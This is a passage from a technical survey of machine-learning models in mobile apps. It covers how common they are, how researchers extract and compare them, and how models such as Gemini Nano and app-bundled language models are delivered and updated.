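Finance is less dominant when measured by installs. Multiplying the number of apps in each category by their average installs gives about 0.4 billion installs for finance, 1.3 billion for photography and 5.2 billion for productivity. A few very popular apps probably account for most of the productivity total. Education has more AI apps than photography, but most have few installs, and their total is about 39 million.

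Food and drink ranks fifth among all the categories, seemingly because a few companies publish large numbers of apps. Delivery Direto by Kekanto published 353 of the AI apps, and Tiffin Tom published 75. These look like copies of a template, with one app per restaurant, so a single decision to include an AI library could add hundreds of apps to the total. A category's share therefore measures how many published apps contain AI, which can be far more than the number of developers who chose to include it.

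Finance also leads, together with photography, when only TensorFlow Lite is counted, according to 42matters. Finance's high share in the count by Li and colleagues is therefore less likely to be a result of the cloud services and older methods included in that count.

The newest of these surveys sorts apps by field instead of store category. Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to assign each AI component to a field, then placed each app in the field where most of its components fell. Of the 1,366 apps, 643 went to data analysis, 634 to computer vision, 43 to language and 30 to sound. Data analysis is hard to interpret as an app's purpose, since any app with a model has to prepare its input and process its results. The split by component is probably closer to what users see, with 55% of components in computer vision and 27% in data analysis. Object detection is again the most common task, with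 a quarter of all components.

### The same question on the iPhone

Hu and colleagues found models in 190 of the 2,312 most popular free iPhone apps, or 8.2%, and in 1.6% of their Android apps. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the iPhone list covers only about the top 92 apps in each of 25 categories, while the Android set is more than ten times as large.

It is fairer to compare the iPhone share with the 3.6% for the top 89 Android apps per category in September 2018. The share in the longer Android lists rose from 1.3% to 2.3% by April 2021. If the share among the top apps rose in proportion, it was about 6.4% by then. The iPhone data are from September 2022, a year and a half later. On this rough calculation, the two platforms differ little.

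The team also examined the iPhone versions of 390 Android apps that contained a model, and found a model in only 104 of them. An iPhone version may do the same job through a server or with functions that Apple provides. The team kept only models that they could load and run, so an app with an encrypted model would not have counted. The five most common categories were photo and video (44 apps), shopping (33), social networking (22), health and fitness (20) and travel (17). Most of the models worked on images, as on Android.

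### On the phone or in the cloud

Surveys differ on whether apps that use AI mostly run it on the phone. In April 2021, Almeida and colleagues found 524 popular apps that called AI services from Google or Amazon, and 377 that included a framework for running models on the phone. The number calling cloud services had grown 2.33 times since February 2020, so it must have been about 225 then, slightly below the 236 apps with a framework. Apps used the cloud services to identify faces, read barcodes, analyse video and run chatbots. Phones can easily read barcodes themselves, so some of the calls may not go to a server.

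Li and colleagues report the opposite balance: 76.2% on-device deep learning, 23.4% cloud services and 0.5% older methods on the phone. The on-device deep learning figure combines frameworks made for phones, such as TensorFlow Lite (42.1%), general frameworks, such as TensorFlow (16.7%), and "computer vision frameworks" (17.4%), which are OpenCV and a text-reading product from the Chinese company Baidu. The team's keyword for OpenCV refers to the part of the library that holds mostly older methods, such as decision trees. Without the computer vision group, on-device deep learning drops to 58.8%.

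The three groups also don't show which apps use both on-device and cloud AI. About a quarter of the AI apps use more than one framework. Of those with two, 21.9% combine TensorFlow Lite with Google's cloud service, and of those with three, 66.4% combine both with TensorFlow. The two combinations make up about 7% of all the AI apps, yet the three groups add up to 100%, so Li and colleagues must have either assigned each mixed app to one group or counted frameworks instead of apps.

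Neither survey can detect an app that sends data to its developer's own server, so both probably understate cloud use. They show at most that, up to 2021, on-device models were common among apps with AI, and that a large minority of these apps, perhaps a majority of the most popular ones, used the cloud.

### Language models

Language models have shifted the balance towards the cloud. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* is the most detailed study of how Android apps use them. Its three researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for open-source Android apps with any of 33 terms, such as "openai", "llama" and "gemini", and then checked the candidates by hand. Most of the hits were false, partly because terms such as "palm" and "falcon" have other meanings. In the end they had 149 apps, which they sorted by where the language model runs:

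| Where the language model runs | Apps |
|---|---|
| On the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Google, which the app calls directly | 132 |
| On a company's website, which the app displays | 6 |
| On a server that the developer or user runs | 5 |
| On the phone | 2 |
| In more than one of these places | 4 |

Of the 149 apps, 4 (2.7%) can run a model on the phone. Two always do, and the other two are among the four mixed apps. One of the two that always do is Futo Keyboard, which runs small versions of Llama, a language model, and Whisper, a speech recogniser. Over half of the 149 apps (84) are chatbots, and 111 use models from OpenAI.

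This sample is weak evidence about the apps that most people install. The median project has eight stars, GitHub's measure of approval, and 101 of the 149 have a single contributor. A developer working alone can call a company's service with a few lines of code, but running a model on the phone requires software that the researchers found developers had to build themselves. Large companies may find that easier. Three of the four mixed apps are in the top quarter for stars and contributors, which suggests that better-resourced projects offer both options, but four apps are too few to be confident.

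Speed is one reason to rely on the cloud. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) compared one language-model app running on a phone, on a nearby server and through a cloud service. A meaningful answer took more than 30 seconds with compressed versions of Llama 3.2 on the phone, and less than 10 seconds with the cloud service. Phones and small models have improved since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Output quality is another problem with small language models. *Less Is More* (2026) describes putting one into Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android. The game needed its data in a fixed format, but a 600 MB model kept adding extra formatting marks. It also produced words with the wrong number of letters, even though the instructions specified the length, and the game couldn't use those words. The model was about 36 times the size of the largest MobileNet, so it also took up far more of users'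 storage than an ordinary image model.

Gemini Nano is Google's attempt to solve both the size problem and the format problem. Apps share the model instead of each shipping a copy. In *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O*, Shi (2026) announced that developers could try the next version, Gemini Nano 4, which would arrive on expensive phones later in the year. A planned function will return answers in a format that the developer defines, which the word game lacked. Developers can also run their own models with LiteRT-LM, Google's software for language models on phones.

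Another new Google tool lets an app run a model on the phone or in the cloud. The developer can allow only one of these, or prefer one and let the software use the other when necessary. An app with such a fallback belongs in both the on-device and cloud categories of the older surveys, and the same feature may run on the phone for one user and on a server for another.

No one has published a count of the apps that use Gemini Nano, or of those that bundle or download their own language model. Counting the Gemini Nano apps is probably feasible, because each one has to contain code that calls Google's functions, and a search for the names of those functions would find it. Researchers would still need to check whether each app falls back on the cloud.

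The large counts from recent years measure what developers advertise. Liu and colleagues searched app descriptions and found that 0.7% of the apps then on Google Play appeared to use AI. In the scan reported by TechRadar, Cybernews found that 38,630 of 1.8 million apps (2.1%) claimed AI features. The two teams selected apps differently, so the threefold rise is only a rough measure of how much more often developers mention AI. Many of the newer apps may be chatbots that run entirely on someone else's servers.

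## Recovering the models and describing them

After listing the apps that contain a framework, researchers still have to find each model file, identify its format and read its contents. They lose some models at every step. In 2018 Xu and colleagues started with 211 apps that used deep learning and could describe models from only 42 of them. Researchers therefore know about on-device models only from the files they could read, many of which are copies of one another.

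### From the package to a readable model

The search begins with file names. gaugeNN looks for 69 formats, each a pair of a framework and a file ending, but these formats use only 42 different endings because frameworks share them. Six frameworks use `.pb`, for example, so a researcher cannot tell from the ending alone which framework produced the file, or whether it is a model at all.

Developers also name their files as they like. Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear convention. Some shortened `.tflite` to `.tfl` or `.lite`, and others used names with no extension, such as `3_class_model`. Among the model files their tool found on Google Play, 318 ended in `.bin` and only 83 in `.tflite`. The tool therefore also accepts files based on their folder name, such as `models`. Of 100 files it identified on Google Play, 97 were models, as were 91 of 100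 from the Chinese stores. Sun and colleagues did not measure how many model files the tool missed.

gaugeNN then looks inside each candidate file for a format's marker, a check modelled on Netron, an open-source program that displays the structure of neural networks. The check is quick enough to run on every candidate, but a file with the right marker can still be damaged or incomplete. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, used a stricter test, loading each file into TensorFlow Lite, running it on random numbers, and discarding any that failed. Neither test can confirm an encrypted model, which has no readable marker and will not load.

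A confirmed file describes a graph, in which each layer passes its results to the next. The analysis tool goes through the layers, records the type of each, and counts its weights and the arithmetic it needs. The first layer of MobileNet is a convolution. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them at each position, and adds up the results. It has 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and applies them at 112 × 112 positions. Leaving out a few correction terms, that gives:

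- weights: 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864;
- multiplications: 864 × 112 × 112 = 10,838,016, or about 10.8 million.

The number of operations shows roughly how much work the phone must do to run a model. This number depends on the input size, since a larger picture has more positions to process. gaugeNN reads the input size from the model file, generates a random input of that size, and counts the operations during one run.

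### What drops out on the way

The share of apps that yield a model varies widely between studies. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) has the broadest sample of the three in the table, 173,905 apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022, but its search was limited to TensorFlow Lite models.

| Survey | Apps with a framework | Apps that yielded a model | Models recovered | Models analysed |
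|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2018 | 211 | 71 (34%) | 176 | 98, from 42 apps |
| Almeida and colleagues, 2021 | 377 | 342 (91%) | 1,666 | 1,666 |
| *Investigating White-Box Attacks*, 2021–22 | 674 | At most 244 (36%) | 244 | 244 |

Xu and colleagues looked only for models in the formats of five frameworks, but 34 of their 211 apps used home-made engines and others used closed commercial frameworks. They suggest that the remaining apps hid their models well or downloaded them later. Of the 176 models they recovered, they could not read 78 because the models were encrypted or in a secret format, such as SenseTime's.

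By 2021 most models were TensorFlow Lite files, whose public format probably explains much of the higher recovery rate in Almeida and colleagues' survey. The third study's rate may be low because its search accepted any package under the name `org.tensorflow`. That name also covers the full version of TensorFlow, whose models have a different format. Other apps may have contained the library without using it.

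The way a survey finds apps can also hide what it misses. Huang, Hu and Chen searched 62,822 image-related apps for files with TensorFlow Lite names and found 267 working models in 101 apps. Their search would have missed apps that download or disguise their models, and their figures don't show how many.

The missing models can change a conclusion completely. Xu and colleagues report that 6.32% of the models were quantized, which in a sample of this size means six models. The share among all 176 recovered models depends on the 78 that they could not read:

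- if none of the 78 were quantized: 6 / 176 = 3.4%;
- if all of them were: 84 / 176 = 47.7%.

Neither extreme is likely, but even this range ignores the 140 apps that yielded no model at all.

The models that can't be recovered are not a random sample either. Sun and colleagues found that encryption was much more common among apps with SenseTime's framework than among those with TensorFlow, and the two are used for different things. They found liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, in 349 apps with SenseTime's framework and in nine with TensorFlow Lite. These results give reason to doubt the argument by Almeida and colleagues, who cite the same study, that the hidden models are probably similar to the visible ones. Surveys of readable models therefore probably undercount commercial models for identity checks. They probably also overstate how many apps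 use free public models, since a company that paid to train its own has more reason to hide it.

### Small image networks, and few optimisations

The 2018 models were generally small, and most were image networks. Of those that Xu and colleagues could analyse, 87.7% were convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and 7.8% were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text and speech. The median model file was 1.6 MB, a tenth of the 16 MB they give for MobileNet. At 32 bits per weight, 1.6 MB holds about 400,000 weights.

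The median model needed about 10 million operations per run, slightly less than the first layer of MobileNet. This figure covers only some of the TensorFlow and ncnn models, because others had no fixed input size. The team estimated that 80% of the models they measured would run in under 15 milliseconds on a good phone processor of the time. The framework library averaged 7.5 MB and often took up more space than the model. Twenty-four apps carried more than one framework, which added about 5.4 MB.

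The samples from 2021 also consist mainly of image models. Huang, Hu and Chen chose apps that work with images, and 255 of the 267 models they recovered were convolutional networks. Almeida and colleagues did not restrict their sample to such apps, but it was still mostly image models. The number of weights and operations varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the models in their sample, so a typical size is a poor estimate for any given app.

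TensorFlow Lite's share depends on whether one counts apps or models. In September 2018, the full TensorFlow was the most common framework, used in 51 of the 211 apps, ahead of TensorFlow Lite (31) and ncnn (28). By April 2021, 1,436 of the 1,666 recovered models (86%) were TensorFlow Lite files. Another 176 were for Caffe, an older framework from Berkeley, although its successor had appeared in 2017. The rest were for ncnn (46), TensorFlow (5) and a framework from the chip maker Qualcomm (3).

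TensorFlow Lite's share is lower when counted by apps rather than models. Li and colleagues found it in 41.5% of the AI apps that used a single framework, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) found it in nearly half of all apps with deep learning. The counts differ partly because apps often carry several models, almost five each in Almeida and colleagues' sample, and partly because TensorFlow Lite files are easier to recover than most.

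The 2018 and 2021 samples are too different to show whether quantization has become more common. In 2018, six models, or 6% of the total, were quantized. In 2021, about 20% of the TensorFlow Lite models stored weights as 8-bit numbers, and about 10% also used 8-bit numbers for the intermediate results. But Xu and colleagues also report that two thirds of their TensorFlow Lite models in 2018 were quantized. At least one of the six quantized models was in TensorFlow's format, so two thirds can only mean two out of three or four out of six. Comparing only TensorFlow Lite models would therefore show a fall from two thirds to 20%, but the 2018 figure would be based on six models at most.

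Almeida and colleagues also looked for two other ways of shrinking a model, clustering (making many weights share a few values) and pruning (setting unimportant weights to zero), but found no sign of either. No layer names had the prefixes that Google's tools add for these methods. Developers often remove the pruning prefix before release, so its absence alone proves little. The weights themselves are more convincing evidence against pruning, because only 3.15% of them were close to zero.

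### Language models

The language models that developers now put on phones are hundreds of times larger than the models of 2018. *Less Is More* lists seven candidate models for its word game, from 614 MB to 3.9 GB, and the game offers users two of them. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a mental health app that uses similar models, with most weights stored in 4 bits. The table compares three of these models with the largest MobileNet. Dividing a model's file size in bits by its number of weights shows how strongly it is compressed.

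| Model | Weights | File size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, unquantized | 4.2 million | 16.9 MB | 32 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | About 600 million | 614 MB | About 8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.5 billion | About 900 MB | About 5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | About 2.6 billion | 2,583 MB | About 8 |

Qwen2 averages almost 5 bits per weight because its compression method keeps more precision in some layers. The same calculation casts doubt on the size that *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* also lists for a 4-bit version of Gemma. At 0.53 GB for 2 billion weights, that model would have only about 2 bits per weight.

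Quantization was optional for the small models of 2018, but an app that runs a language model is often unusable without it. At 32 bits per weight, Gemma 4 E2B would take up more than 10 GB. *Less Is More* offers even the compressed version only on phones with at least 8 GB of memory.

These models are also harder to find and measure. gaugeNN's list omits two of their common file formats, `.litertlm` and GGUF. A file of several hundred megabytes is too large for an ordinary app package, so the app usually has to download it, and someone who unpacks the app will not find it. Operations are harder to count because a language model runs again for each piece of text it produces. The total therefore depends on the length of the answer, whereas an image network does the same amount of work for every picture.

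Models that belong to the operating system are harder to recover than those inside apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that Apple devices ship with hundreds of such models. To study them, researchers had to take apart the system software and use a device with its protections removed. Gemini Nano on Android is similarly hard to recover, since AICore stores it outside any app.

### Finding exact copies

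The quickest way to find copies is to compare hashes. A hash function such as MD5 turns a file of any length into a short code. Identical files always have the same code, and changing a single byte almost always changes the code. A researcher can therefore compare millions of files without opening any of them as a model.

Almeida and colleagues did this for their 1,666 models and report that 318 (19.1%) were unique. "Unique" could mean that there were 318 distinct models, or that 318 models appeared only once. The first reading seems more natural. If it is right, each distinct model appeared 5.2 times on average.

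Elsewhere, the paper reports that 80.9% of the models were shared by two or more apps, which is 100% minus 19.1%. This subtraction works only if the 318 are models that occurred once. In the small example, subtracting the three distinct models leaves 70%, although 90% of the files have a copy. The 80.9% figure also assumes that no app held two copies of the same model. Whether the 318 are distinct models or models that occurred once, at least 80% of the files had an identical copy somewhere in the sample.

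Huang, Hu and Chen compared the weights of 267 models and found that 213 (79.8%) were identical to at least one other. Of these, 182 came from Google's Mobile Vision kit. The sample had only 101 apps, so the 182 files are presumably copies of a few models that the kit adds to each app. Many of the developers may not have chosen these models themselves, because the models came with the kit. The high rate of duplication in such surveys reflects the popularity of a few kits as well as deliberate copying by developers.

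Hashes can also identify copies of encrypted models, provided the copies are encrypted in the same way. Sun and colleagues used them to compare models they could not read, and found one SenseTime model for liveness detection in 81 apps. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique. The share was 75% on Google Play but 19% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant, where many apps use the same commercial kits. Most of this reuse may be legitimate, but in 60 cases different companies were using the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies.

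To find copies of public models, Li and colleagues compared the hashes of 23,466 models from apps with those of 90 TensorFlow Lite models in Google's model library. They found 175 apps that shipped one of the 90 under a new name. A detector of everyday objects was renamed `detect.tflite`, and a model that redraws photographs in the style of a painting was renamed `art-photo-384.tflite`. At least 17 publishers used the object detector.

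The paper gives the share as 0.7%, which it gets by dividing 175 apps by 23,466 models. The true share of apps is higher, because the divisor should be the number of apps that contained a readable model, which must be smaller since many apps contain several. The figure also covers only exact copies of 90 files. A developer can change a public model's hash without changing its weights by adding a list of labels or converting the model again with different settings.

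### Finding adapted models

Many developers fine-tune a public model before shipping it, training it further on their own examples and often changing only the last layers. The early layers detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. Fine-tuning changes the file's hash, so researchers have to compare the layers one by one.

Almeida and colleagues hashed each layer's weights. After removing duplicates, they found that 9.02% of the remaining models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model, and that 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers. If 318 models remained, these percentages correspond to about 29 and 13 models. The true share of adapted models is probably higher, because they compared the apps' models only with one another and would have missed a model adapted from a public one unless another app in the sample used the same base.

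Huang, Hu and Chen also compared app models with public ones. Their tool turns each model into a list of layers, recording each layer's name, output shape and data type. It then finds the longest sequence of layers that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Structural similarity is twice the number of layers in this sequence divided by the total number of layers in both models. For pairs that score at least 0.8, the tool also compares the weights position by position. Parametric similarity is the length of the longest unbroken run of identical layers divided by the number of positions compared.

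Suppose a developer takes a public network with 66 layers and replaces the last two:

- structural similarity: 2 × 64 / (66 + 66) = 0.97;
- parametric similarity: 64 / 66 = 0.97.

Suppose the developer also retrains layer 33. The structure stays the same, but the longest unbroken run of identical layers shrinks to the first 32. Parametric similarity falls to 32 / 66 = 0.48, even though 63 of the 66 layers are still identical. A low score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model is original.

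The structural measure also has weaknesses. Two layers match only if their names, shapes and number types are the same, so a developer who renames the layers, changes the input image size or quantizes the weights can make a close copy look unrelated. The measure can also flag models that nobody copied, because a team that trains MobileNet from scratch on its own data gets the same structure with different weights.

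Huang, Hu and Chen excluded the 182 models from Google's kit and compared the other 85 with the 91 models in Google's public library. Of the 85, 43 (50.6%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model, 21 of them to versions of MobileNet. Only six of the 43 also shared more than 95% of their weights with the public model. So about half of the 85 use a public design, but far fewer are public models with only a new final layer.

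The paper's introduction and conclusion give the share with a similar structure as 61.2%, but that figure seems to be a mistake. It equals 52 out of 85, and 52 is the number of models that resembled another app's model. The paper's breakdown by type of model supports a count of 43 for similar structure.

*Smart App Attack* (2022) compares the structures of two networks by counting the layers that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This suits fine-tuned models, which often have a few extra layers. The researchers then compared the weights to tell whether a developer had kept the layers from the public model fixed or trained them further. Like any comparison with a library, this method can only identify models whose originals are in the library.

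### One model in many apps

Reuse means that a fault in one model can affect many apps. If a public object detector fails on pictures taken in poor light, every app that ships it has the same weakness, and a developer who received the model inside a kit may not know about it. Reuse also weakens secrecy. Sun and colleagues extracted 18 encrypted models from running apps, and those models were used in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with protected models. A company gains little by guarding its copy carefully if another customer of the same supplier does not. An attacker does not need to extract a public model, because the original is already published.

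Copies also distort the quantization figures, since a few quantized files in a popular kit could account for many of the models with 8-bit weights. Researchers should count each distinct model once to learn how developers design models, but count every copy, ideally weighted by installs, to learn what runs on people's phones. The two counts can differ greatly for the same 1,666 files.

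## How models reach phones and how they are updated

When a developer finds a fault in a model, every phone that has the model needs a new copy. Whether and how quickly a phone gets one depends on how the model reached it. The table compares five delivery routes.

| Route | What a new model requires | Can the old one linger? | What protects the file | Can a researcher see the model in the APK? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
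| Inside the APK | A new app release, which each phone must install | Yes, on every phone that does not update | The signature on the package | Yes |
| Google Play's asset and AI packs | A new app release | Yes, on phones that keep the old app | The signature, for packs installed with the app; private app storage, for later downloads | Not in the base package |
| The developer's server or a hosting service | A new file on the server, and an app that looks for it | Yes, if the app does not check or cannot download | Private app storage and any check the developer adds | No, only the download code |
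| ML Kit's shared copy in Google Play services | A release by Google | Until the phone receives the new model | Google Play services | No, though the manifest may name it |
| AICore | A release by Google | As a backup for up to three days, or for good if the phone cannot run the new version | The Android system | No, only the calls to it |

### Through Google Play

A model in the `assets/` folder changes only when the developer publishes a new version of the app. Android checks the package's signature on installation and accepts an update only if the same key signed it. Anyone else who alters the model must therefore sign the package with a different key, as makers of repackaged apps do.

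Users can keep running an old version of an app. Google offers developers a function that recommends or forces an update from inside the app. The app's own code must call this function, so developers cannot use it to update phones running an old version that lacks the call.

Since June 2020, when the Android Developers Blog announced Play Asset Delivery, developers have also been able to put large files in separate packs that Google Play stores and delivers. Google designed these packs for games. A version for models, Play for On-device AI, opened for early access in October 2024 and is still in beta. Its AI packs hold only models, and the code that runs them must go elsewhere in the app. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* sets out three ways to deliver a pack:

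- *install-time*: the pack arrives with the app, as an additional APK;
- *fast-follow*: the download starts by itself once the app is installed;
- *on-demand*: the app requests the pack while it runs.

All three tie the model to the app's version, so a corrected model needs a new app release. Google Play downloads the changes to the app and its packs, then replaces the app, marks the old packs as invalid, and applies the changes to them. The new code therefore never runs with the old model, but for a short time after an update the app may have no model. Google asks developers to show an "update in progress" notice in that case.

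Google Play unpacks fast-follow and on-demand packs into the app's internal storage, where the app can overwrite them. Google tells developers to treat the files as read-only because later patches rely on them being intact.

A researcher who has only the base package sees none of these packs, not even the install-time ones, and cannot always make the app download the others on a test phone. If the researcher installs an old APK by hand, Google Play may not recognise it and will then ask for confirmation before sending any packs. Confirming replaces the old app with the store's current version, so the researcher is no longer testing the old one.

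Developers can also send different models to different phones, based on memory, chip or phone model. In Google's example, one pack goes to a particular phone model, another goes to phones with at least 6 GB of memory, and the rest get nothing. A survey that imitates a single phone would find at most one of these variants.

### From a server

A developer can update a model without releasing a new version of the app by storing the model on a server. Google's *Use a custom TensorFlow Lite model on Android* explains how to do this with Firebase, its collection of online services for app developers. The developer uploads a TensorFlow Lite file to Firebase under a name, and the app requests the model by that name when it needs it. The developer can also give different groups of users different models to compare them.

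How soon a corrected model reaches a phone through Firebase depends on which of three download settings the app uses. The first makes the app wait while it downloads the latest model, which Firebase advises against in most cases. The second uses the copy on the phone and downloads any newer one in the background, so the flawed model runs at least once more after the correction is released. The third uses the copy on the phone without checking for a newer one. Firebase recommends it only if the developer gives each new model a new name and sends that name to the app through another service. Otherwise, the phone keeps the old model indefinitely. The developer can also restrict downloads to Wi-Fi or to times when the phone is charging, which delays the correction on some phones and may block it on others.

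A developer who keeps the model on a server can replace it without changing the app's code, but old versions of the app will also download the new model. If the new model expects a larger picture or returns its answers in a different order, the old code will fail or misread the result. Google Play's packs avoid this risk, and a developer using a server can prevent it by uploading the new model under a new name that only the new version of the app requests.

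Google keeps a hash for each model on Firebase, and the hash changes when a new file is available. A developer who runs a private server has to build an equivalent, and the app should compare the downloaded file's hash with the expected one before loading the model. *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management* describes a project that moved its models out of the APK so they could be updated separately from the app, with small incremental updates and a way to return to the previous model.

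An analyst who unpacks the APK sees the download code and perhaps the model's name. The model file is readable once it reaches a phone, because Firebase stores it there in its standard format.

### Through ML Kit

Who updates an ML Kit model depends on how the app gets it. Developers can include the models for text recognition, face detection and barcode scanning in the app ("bundled") or leave them to Google Play services ("unbundled"). Some features, such as translation, have too many models to include, so the app downloads the ones it needs.

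Google updates an unbundled model without any action by the developer or user, and one copy serves every app that uses it. A bundled model changes only after Google releases a new version of the ML Kit library, the developer rebuilds the app with it, and the user installs the updated app. Updating a downloaded translation model also requires a new app release.

Huang, Hu and Chen found 182 models from Google's Mobile Vision kit inside apps. To correct them, the developer of every app would have had to publish an update. When apps share one copy of a model, a single download per phone corrects all of them. The drawback is that the model can change without the developer's knowledge. If Finix's card scanner uses the unbundled text recogniser, Google could change how it reads digits without Finix, or the shop that installed Finix's kit, releasing an update.

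Researchers can sometimes detect unbundled models from an app's manifest, where developers can ask Google Play to fetch a model at installation. An entry for `barcode` requests the barcode scanner. If developers omit the entry, the manifest doesn't show that the app uses the model, and the phone downloads it when someone first uses the feature. The feature fails until the download finishes.

### One model for the whole phone

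AICore delivers and updates Gemini Nano, as Google Play services does for ML Kit's unbundled models. AICore requires Android 14 or later and a phone that Google and the manufacturer support.

The system downloads a new version in the background. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the phone then keeps both the old and the new model for up to three days. If the new one causes an error, the phone can switch back immediately without downloading gigabytes again. Once the system confirms that the update is stable, it deletes the old copy. Google publishes this explanation mainly for users who wonder why AICore takes up so much space.

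AICore cannot access the internet directly, so it downloads models through Private Compute Services, a separate app whose source code Google publishes. Google also keeps a list of the other packages AICore can connect to, and changes it only with a full operating system update. These rules limit who can interfere with a download, but Google's description does not cover how the phone verifies the model file.

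Phones do not all run the same version of Gemini Nano. Developers can get the name of a phone's version by calling `getBaseModelName()`, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. If an app records this name with each answer, its developer can later tell which version produced a bad one.

In July 2026, Chang (2026), in *Build intelligent Android apps*, put the number of devices with Gemini Nano at more than 140 million. Far fewer can run the newest version, Gemini Nano 4. Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables*, reported that it arrived on three Samsung phones that month. By late August, Google listed seven phones that could run it: the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, took this list as a sign that hardware now matters more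 than the Android version, and that older high-end phones may never get the newest features through a software update.

Li (2026) reported in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that Gemini Intelligence, Google's own set of AI features, needs at least Gemini Nano 3. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that the features were coming to the Pixel 10, which was not on the August list of Nano 4 phones. The features may therefore run on different models.

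A Pixel 10 can have an older model than a Pixel 11 even if its user installs every update, so this fragmentation differs from the familiar kind, which arises when users do not install updates. According to the Android Developers Blog, Google tries to make results more consistent by testing each ready-made function, such as summarisation, in each supported language, using language models, statistics and human raters. Where the results fall short, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts Gemini Nano for that function. These adapters probably help less with free-form prompts written by developers, so such prompts need testing on every version that the app's users have.

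### What researchers have measured

Almeida and colleagues ran the only survey that checked Google Play's additional channels for models, and found none there. In April 2021, they downloaded 16,653 popular apps, along with their packs and older "expansion files", and all the models they found were in the main APK. They repeated the download while imitating a Samsung phone three Android generations older, and found no models made for particular devices.

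That result was plausible in 2021. Play Asset Delivery was ten months old, AI packs did not exist, and a typical model took up a few megabytes at most, far below the 100 MB limit on an APK. The team could recognise only readable models, so it would have missed an encrypted model in a pack. It also did not follow downloads from developers' own servers, so any app that relied entirely on them is among the 35 with a framework but no readable model.

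The finding does not apply to language models, which exceed the 200 MB limit on the base package. Google allows 1.5 GB per pack and, for most apps, a total of 4 GB across on-demand and fast-follow packs. An app that ships its own language model has to use packs or a server.

The largest study of updates is by Li and colleagues. They used the AndroZoo archive, which groups versions of an app by package name. They extracted the models from each version and compared their hashes. Of 4,818 apps that had been updated, 2,225 (46.18%) had changed a model.

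Li and colleagues also counted versions. The paper's text says that 80.3% of the AI apps were updated no more than five times, but the chart's legend defines this group as apps with one to four versions. An app with four versions has had three updates, so the group had fewer updates than the text suggests. The archive may also lack versions that its crawler never collected.

The two results are hard to reconcile. If 80.3% of apps had fewer than five versions, then 19.7% had five or more. The 4,818 updated apps are 20.5% of the paper's stated total of 23,466 apps. If both figures described the same apps, only 0.8% would have had two, three or four versions, while 10.3% had five to nine, which is implausible. The total may be wrong, since the paper elsewhere uses 23,466 as a number of models, or the two figures may come from different samples.

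The 46.18% also refers to apps, not to updates. An app that changed its model once in twenty releases counts the same as one that changed it every time. Suppose every update had the same chance of changing a model, and every app had the same number of updates:

- with 1 update per app, the chance would be 46%;
- with 5 updates, 1 − (1 − 0.4618)^(1/5) = 12%;
- with 10 updates, 1 − (1 − 0.4618)^(1/10) = 6%.

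So the figure is compatible with developers replacing models often or rarely.

A model's hash can change without the developer retraining the model. Quantizing the model or encrypting its file with a new key changes the hash. A new version of a kit can also bring a new model with it, which the developer may not notice. Li and colleagues also found that apps often moved between TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, in both directions. Such a move changes the model's format, and so its hash, even if the network stays the same. A new hash also doesn't show that the model improved, since an update can introduce faults.

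An unchanged hash is firmer evidence than a new one, but the app may still behave differently if the developer changed the code that prepares the input or interprets the output. A model from a server can also change without any trace in the package. To find out what a new hash means, a researcher has to load both versions and compare their layers and weights, as in the search for adapted models.

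### Correcting a 1.6 MB classifier

Suppose an app with a million users includes a 1.6 MB image classifier, the median size in 2018, and the developer finds that it mislabels one kind of picture. The developer retrains and converts the model, replaces the file in `assets/` and publishes a new version of the app, perhaps to a small share of users first.

How quickly phones install the update is an assumption here, not a measurement. Assume that 5% of phones never update, and that each day 10% of the other phones still on the old version do. The number of phones with the flawed classifier after *t* days is then 50,000 + 950,000 × 0.9^*t*:

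- after 7 days: about 504,000;
- after 30 days: about 90,000;
- after 90 days: about 50,000.

If only 5% updated each day, about 254,000 phones would still have the flawed model after 30 days. In both calculations, almost all the phones that end up keeping the flawed model are those that never update. If the old version contains the call that forces an update, the developer can use it to update any of these phones where someone still opens the app. Otherwise the fault lasts until the owner updates or removes the app, or replaces the phone.

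If the developer had used Firebase with background updates, the old app would have downloaded the new classifier the next time someone opened it with a connection, and run it the time after that. The flawed model would then remain mainly on phones where nobody opens the app, and it does no harm there. It would also remain on phones that are always offline when the app is open, or that never meet a download condition such as being on Wi-Fi. The developer could safely drop the Wi-Fi condition for a 1.6 MB file.

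The download costs little either way. Din and colleagues give a figure of $30,000 for 250 TB, or 12 cents per GB. At that price, downloading a million copies of the classifier (1,600 GB) would cost about $190.

### Correcting a 2.6 GB language model

Suppose the same million phones run Gemma 4 E2B, a 2,583 MB model, inside an app, and the model gives dangerous answers to some medical questions. Sending a million copies from the developer's own server would cost about $310,000 at the same rate. Google Play charges nothing extra for AI packs, which is a strong reason to use them.

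*Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026) reports a developer's test of this route with the same model. The file exceeded the limit for one pack, so the developer split it in two, delivered the halves as on-demand packs, and had the app join them on the phone. In this test, the packs and the joined copy together needed 4.8 GB of storage until the app deleted the packs.

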